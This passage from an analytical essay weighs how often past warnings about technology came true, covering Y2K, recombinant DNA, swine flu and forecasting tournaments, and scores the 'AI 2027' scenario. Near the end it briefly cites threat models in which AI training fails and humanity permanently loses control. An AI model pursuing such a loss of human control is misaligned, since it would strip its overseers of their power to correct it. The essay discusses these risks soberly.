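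Later research made the remaining steps look much less likely. The laboratory strain of *E. coli* survived poorly in the human gut. In experiments published in 1979, scientists gave mice bacteria that carried the DNA of a mouse virus and found the bacteria far less infectious than the virus. The authorities began relaxing the rules that year. Laboratories around the world have since done such work routinely, many with only basic precautions, without causing any known epidemic.

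That record is better evidence than the quiet years under strict rules, because it shows what happened after people removed most of the protection. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, came to think that the alarm had been a mistake. But he and the other signers had claimed only that the risk was unknown, which was true, and finding out took several years. The safe record also covers mainly harmless bacteria, so it offers little reassurance about experiments that start with a dangerous germ and make it spread more easily, like the work on bird flu in ferrets.

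### The year 2000 computer problem

Many older programs stored years as two digits, so they would read 2000 as 1900. People feared that these programs would fail or give wrong results, that the errors would then stop essential services, and that failures in electricity, telephones and banking would cause one another.

Programmers could see the first step of the year 2000 problem directly, because the two-digit dates were in the code. The computer consultant Peter de Jager brought the problem to wide attention in 1993 with an article called "Doomsday 2000". Some failures came early. In 1997 a Michigan grocer sued the supplier of its cash registers, which crashed when customers paid with cards that expired in 2000. These incidents proved that the fault could stop a machine, but not that it could cut off a country's electricity.

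Forecasts of the damage from the Y2K bug differed widely. The economist Edward Yardeni put the chance of a global recession at 70%. John Koskinen, who led the US government's preparations, said in late 1999 that he expected no failures on a national scale. By then the US Commerce Department had estimated the total cost of US repairs at about $100 billion.

The failures on 1 January 2000 were mostly small. A ground station that processed pictures from American spy satellites stopped working properly for a few days. In one of the more serious cases, a hospital computer in Sheffield miscalculated women's ages and gave 154 pregnant women wrong results for their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. The error, discovered only months later, showed that an unrepaired date could do harm, but it did not set off a cascade of failures.

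People still dispute whether the Y2K repairs prevented a disaster. The best evidence comes from places that did little. Italy and Russia started late and spent far less than the United States or Britain, but neither had serious trouble, although the US State Department had allowed staff to leave its Moscow embassy in case services failed. Many small American businesses and schools had also prepared little. In *The Y2K Scare*, the economist John Quiggin (2005) uses such comparisons to argue that much of the money was wasted and that many organisations could have waited to repair things until they broke.

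The comparison can't show what would have happened if nobody had made repairs. Countries that spent little on repairs tended to rely less on old computer systems, so they had less to fix. They also received corrected software from American and European suppliers, and those that started late could use what others had learned.

If two-digit dates in power stations and telephone exchanges had been likely to cause a general collapse, some of the less prepared countries should have had at least a partial one. None did, which is strong evidence against that part of the warning. It is much weaker evidence against the claim that large banks, insurers and pension offices had to repair their accounts, because those institutions had the most old code and nearly all of them did the work. The warning was probably right about the fault and the need for many of the repairs, but wrong about how easily the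 failures would spread.

### Hard steps, missing science and motives

| Case | Step people observed | What still had to happen | Who pushed it forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Uranium splits and releases neutrons | Separating enough material, mainly a matter of effort after 1940 | Governments at war |
| Nanotechnology | Chemists handle single atoms and molecules | Several inventions that nobody knew how to make | Nobody wanted grey goo |
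| Cyberattacks | Software breaks machines, and other software spreads worldwide | Doing both at once, on a huge scale | Many attackers, few of whom want a catastrophe |
| Ozone | CFCs break up in the stratosphere | Chemistry, partly unknown, that needed no human help | Companies that wanted to sell CFCs |
| Recombinant DNA | Bacteria copy foreign DNA | Altered bacteria that survive and spread in people | Nobody wanted an epidemic |
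| Year 2000 | Programs store two-digit years | Errors that spread from system to system | Nobody, but the date was certain to arrive |

Fission was the only one of these early signs that clearly removed the main scientific obstacle. Physicists had known for decades that atoms contained enormous energy, but they knew of no reaction that could release it. In the nanotechnology and DNA cases, the observed step was impressive but easier than the remaining steps. This agrees with the 1/P(E) limit, since observing a step that everyone expected, like the two-digit dates, can hardly raise the probability of the whole chain.

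When a feared technology needed only more effort, the outcome depended on whether anyone would make that effort. Bohr correctly identified the obstacle to an atomic bomb in 1939, and a wartime program overcame it within six years. Money could not have produced grey goo in 2000, because nobody knew what to build. A useful question about any precursor is therefore whether a rich and determined group could now complete the remaining steps with methods it already understands.

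Motives matter less when each step can lead to the next without anyone intending the outcome. Nobody wanted to destroy the ozone layer, but people wanted refrigerators and spray cans, and selling them led to the damage. The date change that would trigger the Y2K bug was coming regardless of what anyone wanted. Carlsmith's AI scenario partly resembles the ozone case, because companies have strong reasons to bring about its early steps and the last step can happen without anyone wanting it. Grey goo, at least after Drexler's revision, would have required someone to build it deliberately.

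People at the time could only partly answer these questions. Bohr knew that separating uranium was the hard part, but he and most of his colleagues misjudged how hard it was until Frisch and Peierls did the calculation. Drexler took 18 years to conclude that his industry had no use for free-living replicators. Ozone experts didn't know that the decisive step existed, and their estimates of the danger were lowest the year before the hole was reported.

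## Counting hits, false alarms and misses in technology forecasting

To calculate how often warnings come true, someone has to count all the warnings of a certain kind, including the forgotten ones. To find out whether a warning adds anything, they also need the cases in which nobody warned. That gives four possible outcomes:

| | Serious harm followed | No serious harm followed |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody warned | Hit | False alarm |
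| Nobody warned | Miss | Correct silence |

In an invented example, people warn about 100 of 1,000 new technologies. Ten of those 100 do serious harm, and so do ten of the other 900. A historian who studies only the 20 harmful technologies will find that warnings preceded half of them, while a critic who studies only the warnings will find that 90% were false alarms. Neither can tell whether the warnings had predictive value without also looking at the 900 technologies that nobody warned about. Only 1.1% of those did serious harm, compared with 10% of the technologies that drew warnings, which makes harm about nine times as likely in the second group.

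Hardly anyone records the cases where no one warned of a disaster and none happened. Most studies start from a list of disasters, which leaves out false alarms, or a list of scares, which leaves out misses.

### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

Critics of the precautionary principle, the idea that governments should act against a serious danger before the evidence is conclusive, often say that it causes a lot of needless regulation. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, tested this by collecting 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm. Only four were genuine false alarms, meaning that a government had regulated the suspected danger and later evidence showed with "high confidence" (67 to 95%) that the danger didn't exist.

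Hansen and Tickner classify the other 84 cases in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*. About a third of the 88 were real risks, such as acid rain, which had damaged mountain spruce forests in the eastern United States. They judged the evidence unsettled for another third, such as mobile phones and brain cancer. The rest of the 84 were mostly alarms that no government had acted on, or cases where the critics had considered only one of several risks.

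Four out of 88 understates the rate at which warnings fail. If we leave out the unsettled third, there are four false alarms and about 29 real risks, so 12% of these warnings were false. The study also did not count the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism as a false alarm, because no government restricted the vaccine. That criterion makes sense in a study of regulation, but the claim was certainly a false alarm in the ordinary sense. About 26 cases fell into the remaining categories, and if all of them were also false alarms in that sense, the share would be about half.

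Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objects that the study called many highly uncertain risks "real", for example by treating a statistical association as a proven cause. If Cox is right about half of the 29, the 12% becomes 22%. The list is also biased in the other direction, because it contains only warnings that somebody had dismissed and leaves out those that everyone accepts were correct.

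Hansen and Tickner's chapter appears in the European Environment Agency's second volume of *Late lessons from early warnings*. The first volume, from 2001, contained only cases where early warnings existed and nobody took preventive action. Its editors asked industry representatives for examples of needless precaution and received none they considered suitable. The agency calls its cases "false negatives" because governments failed to act, but the warnings were correct, so they are hits in the table above.

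Hansen and Tickner conclude that false positives are rare compared with false negatives. The two lists can't support that comparison, because different people compiled them by different methods and neither is a sample of all warnings.

### The swine flu that didn't return

Two of the four genuine false alarms began with a real event that officials expected to happen again. In 1971 the US Department of Agriculture decided to have more corn planted because it wrongly expected a crop disease, Southern corn leaf blight, to return. In 1976 health officials made a similar mistake about flu.

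In January 1976 twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain of flu, and one died. The strain resembled the one that had killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918 and 1919. Officials believed that every new strain had caused a major epidemic, and that new strains usually appeared at low levels late in one flu season before spreading widely in the next. Epidemics had also come eleven years apart, in 1946, 1957 and 1968, so another seemed due in the late 1970s. President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole population, and about 40 million people were vaccinated. The epidemic never came, and the vaccination programme led to some deaths.

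The officials' strongest evidence was the perfect record of earlier new strains, but there had been very few such strains. The record was probably also incomplete, because a strain that infected a dozen people and then disappeared could easily have gone unnoticed in earlier decades. Ecologists who study only collapsed populations have the same problem.

Even so, the programme may have been a reasonable bet. Its budget was $135 million, while the 1957 and 1968 epidemics had cost the United States about $7 billion and $3.9 billion. If vaccination could have prevented all of a loss that size, the programme was worth its budget even if the probability of an epidemic was only 2 to 3.5%, ignoring inflation and side effects. One adviser suggested making the vaccine but storing it until there was a clearer sign of an epidemic. The head of the disease-control agency and a few colleagues reportedly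 rejected this because distribution would take too long. We can't judge from a tally of false alarms which side was right, because it records only that the epidemic didn't come.

### How often technology forecasts come true

Some technology forecasts name an event and a year, which makes them easier to score than warnings. In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) tested nine features of such forecasts and found that only the method and how far ahead the forecast looked had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Quantitative methods were best at predicting when an event would happen, while experts were best at predicting whether it would. Forecasters were as likely to expect an event too late as too early.

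Carie Mullins, a co-author of that paper, had already studied the question for the US Defense Department in 2012. New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) reports findings from the 2012 study that largely match the paper's, along with a warning about vague forecasts with no date, measure or testable event. The two studies share an author, so their agreement shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

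Longer-range forecasts are rarer and harder to judge. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. Albright's *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002) reports that an expert panel judged fewer than half of the forecasts good and timely. The table also includes the State of AI Report, an annual review that grades its own predictions, and a forecasting exercise on mental health care.

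| Forecasts | What counted as success | Share that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Dated technology events, up to 10 years ahead | The event came close to the predicted year | 38–39% |
| Dated technology events, 11 or more years ahead | The event came close to the predicted year | 14% |
| 100 innovations expected by 2000 | A panel judged the forecast good and timely | Under 50% |
| 18 predictions about mental health care, made in 1981 for 2011 | The prediction was right about whether something would happen | 72% |
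| 69 predictions about AI, made from 2018 to 2025 | The forecasters graded themselves | 48%, or 57% with half credit for partial successes |

Unusually, half of the mental health exercise's predictions were that something would not happen. Someone tossing a coin would get at least 13 of the 18 right about 5% of the time, so the exercise's 72% accuracy is encouraging but not conclusive.

Kott and Perconti (2018) rated long-range forecasts much more favourably in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*. They took 81 forecasts for 2020 from five sources published between 1991 and 2000, including an adventure novel by an army intelligence officer. Ten senior army scientists judged how far each forecast had come true, and Kott and Perconti described the overall accuracy as "quite high".

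Different scoring rules explain much of the contrast with the 14% in the table. Fye and colleagues counted a forecast as correct only if the event happened within 30% of the forecast period on either side of the predicted date, so a forecast made in 1990 for 2020 succeeded only if the event came between 2011 and 2029. The other 86% may therefore include events that happened earlier or later. Kott and Perconti accepted a technology that arrived at any time up to 2020, in any technologically developed country, even if it was only a tested prototype.

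Kott and Perconti also left out forecasts about nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and about strategy. They counted working prototypes because whether an army uses a weapon depends on politics. For a catastrophe scenario, their results are therefore relevant to whether a dangerous technology will exist, but not to whether people will use it or lose control of it.

Luke Muehlhauser reviewed the evidence on long-range forecasting for Open Philanthropy in 2019 and found it hard to learn much from past records. Many forecasts were too vague to score, and few came with probabilities. Without probabilities, a success rate can be misleading. Someone who gives each of ten disasters a 10% chance and sees one happen has done as well as anyone could expect, but a simple tally would record nine false alarms.

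### Forecasts that people revise as signs appear

*Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (US National Academies, 2010) advises forecasters to watch for "signposts", events suggesting that a disruptive technology is on its way. It also argues that a forecast doesn't have to be accurate to be successful. That is reasonable for a warning, since people may act on it and prevent the harm, but some of the best warnings will then be counted as false alarms.

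The accuracy studies compare methods and time spans, but not forecasters who revised their estimates after seeing a signpost with those who didn't, so they can't show how much signposts help. The nearest evidence is that forecasts up to ten years ahead were nearly three times as likely to get the date right as longer ones. Seeing a signpost may improve a forecast simply because less time is left, but nobody seems to have tested this.

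### What the 2022 tournament got wrong

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament asked 169 superforecasters and experts about both the near future and the risk of human extinction, and all of them gave probabilities. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers, which the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares with the forecasts. Four of the questions concerned AI:

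| What AI achieved | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| The score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| The score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
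| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Superforecasters and experts both expected AI to improve more slowly than it did, but they overestimated progress in climate technology, so they weren't simply too cautious about new technology. Superforecasters expected machines to be capturing 320,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, and experts expected 600,000, but the real figure was 10,000.

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Individually, neither group beat a simple rule that assumed no change or one that extended the current trend, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events or slow trends.

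Forecasters have continued to underestimate AI on some measures. In a survey that opened on 20 April 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to predict the length of software tasks, measured by the time a human expert needs, that AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. The median expert said 3.4 hours. On 8 May, METR reported 3.1 hours for an Anthropic model, up from a record of 1.5 hours when the survey opened.

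### Does early accuracy carry over to the catastrophe?

The experts did better than the superforecasters on AI, and they also thought that AI was more dangerous. Their better record may not be enough to conclude that they are probably right about the danger.

Suppose someone initially trusts the experts and the superforecasters equally. The experts gave the Olympiad result 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did, so the result should raise this person's trust in the experts from 50% to 79%. In 2022, the median probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 was 12% among the experts and 2.1% among the superforecasters. If the person averages these medians, weighted by their trust in each group, their own probability would rise from about 7% to 9.9%.

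The results of all four AI questions reflect a single surprise, faster progress in language models. Multiplying their ratios gives 65, which would raise the estimate to almost 12%, but this counts much of the same evidence four times.

Even the rise to 9.9% assumes that a group better at predicting AI's abilities is better by the same amount at predicting catastrophe, and the tournament provides no support for that. The Forecasting Research Institute found that participants' accuracy on the short-run questions was almost uncorrelated with their estimates of long-term risks. This is only weak evidence that accuracy doesn't carry over, because the participant groups differed very little in accuracy and most of the 38 questions had nothing to do with AI.

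Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that the participants most worried about AI gave extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones. They suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when they are unlikely to be proved wrong. A more charitable explanation is that worried and unworried people expect similar progress in the next few years but disagree about where it leads. In either case, short-run questions can't do much to show who is right, because both sides answer them similarly.

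### Scoring "AI 2027"

"AI 2027" is a detailed scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and others at the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In it, AI systems take over more and more of AI research, which leads to superintelligence during 2027. The authors have graded the scenario's early predictions themselves, mostly by estimating how fast the real world is moving compared with the story.

The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated that AI progress was moving at about 65% of the predicted pace. AI 2027 had predicted that the best score on a coding benchmark would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%, less than a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's yearly revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The 65% figure is an average across categories. Averaging the 15 individual predictions, seven of which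 were about computing power, would have given 75%.

In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead raised the estimate to between 70 and 90% (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). This doesn't necessarily mean that progress had sped up, because they had also dropped some older predictions from the calculation, including the benchmarks for mid-2025. The scenario also predicted that the Chinese government would bring the country's AI projects together by mid-2026. They judged this a miss because, as far as they knew, it hadn't happened.

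Three months later, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the increase. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was therefore speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put this part of the scenario five months ahead of schedule. Even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance of such a large effect by November 2026. They all now expect AI to be able to replace the best human AI researchers sometime in 2027, unless people deliberately slow it down.

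This is a big surprise about an important step, but it depends on a rough estimate for one company. METR would not have been surprised by any overall speed-up between 1.3 and 3 times. At the low end, AI would contribute a factor of only about 1.2.

The scenario's record is good evidence that its authors understand AI progress, though grading by pace is generous. If everything happens in the predicted order but late, the scenario gets a lower percentage rather than a failing grade. Some of the predictions were also easy. The AI Futures Project acknowledges this about a passage on how companies train AI systems to be helpful and honest, which was already true when the scenario came out. The predicted dates for the most important claims about danger haven't arrived yet. Those claims are that such training will fail in much more powerful systems and that people won't correct the failure in time.

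### Choosing a comparison group

The base rate for AI warnings depends heavily on what they are compared with. About a third of the health and environmental warnings that critics had dismissed were real. Most of the military technologies in Kott and Perconti's sample arrived. Warnings of human extinction have never come true, but nobody would be left to record one that did, so that record is less reassuring than the same record would be for flood warnings.

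None of these groups is similar enough to an AI catastrophe to provide a base rate for one. The studies also don't separate warnings whose first step had already happened from the rest, which is the comparison that matters most for judging a precursor. The figure "a third of warnings are real" is a poor guide to AI because critics of regulation largely chose the 88 cases behind it, and most of those cases involved dangers far smaller than the end of human control.

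The tallies are more useful for estimating single steps in a scenario. A sensible starting probability that a new technology will arrive around a predicted year is 40% if the date is within ten years and 15% if it is further away. The chance that it arrives eventually is higher. Forecasts about computers deserve more confidence, since Fye and colleagues found them more accurate than most, and about 80% of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts on computers and communications were right. These figures could help estimate Carlsmith's first premise, that powerful planning AI becomes possible, but there is no record of hits and misses for his fifth, that humanity permanently loses power.
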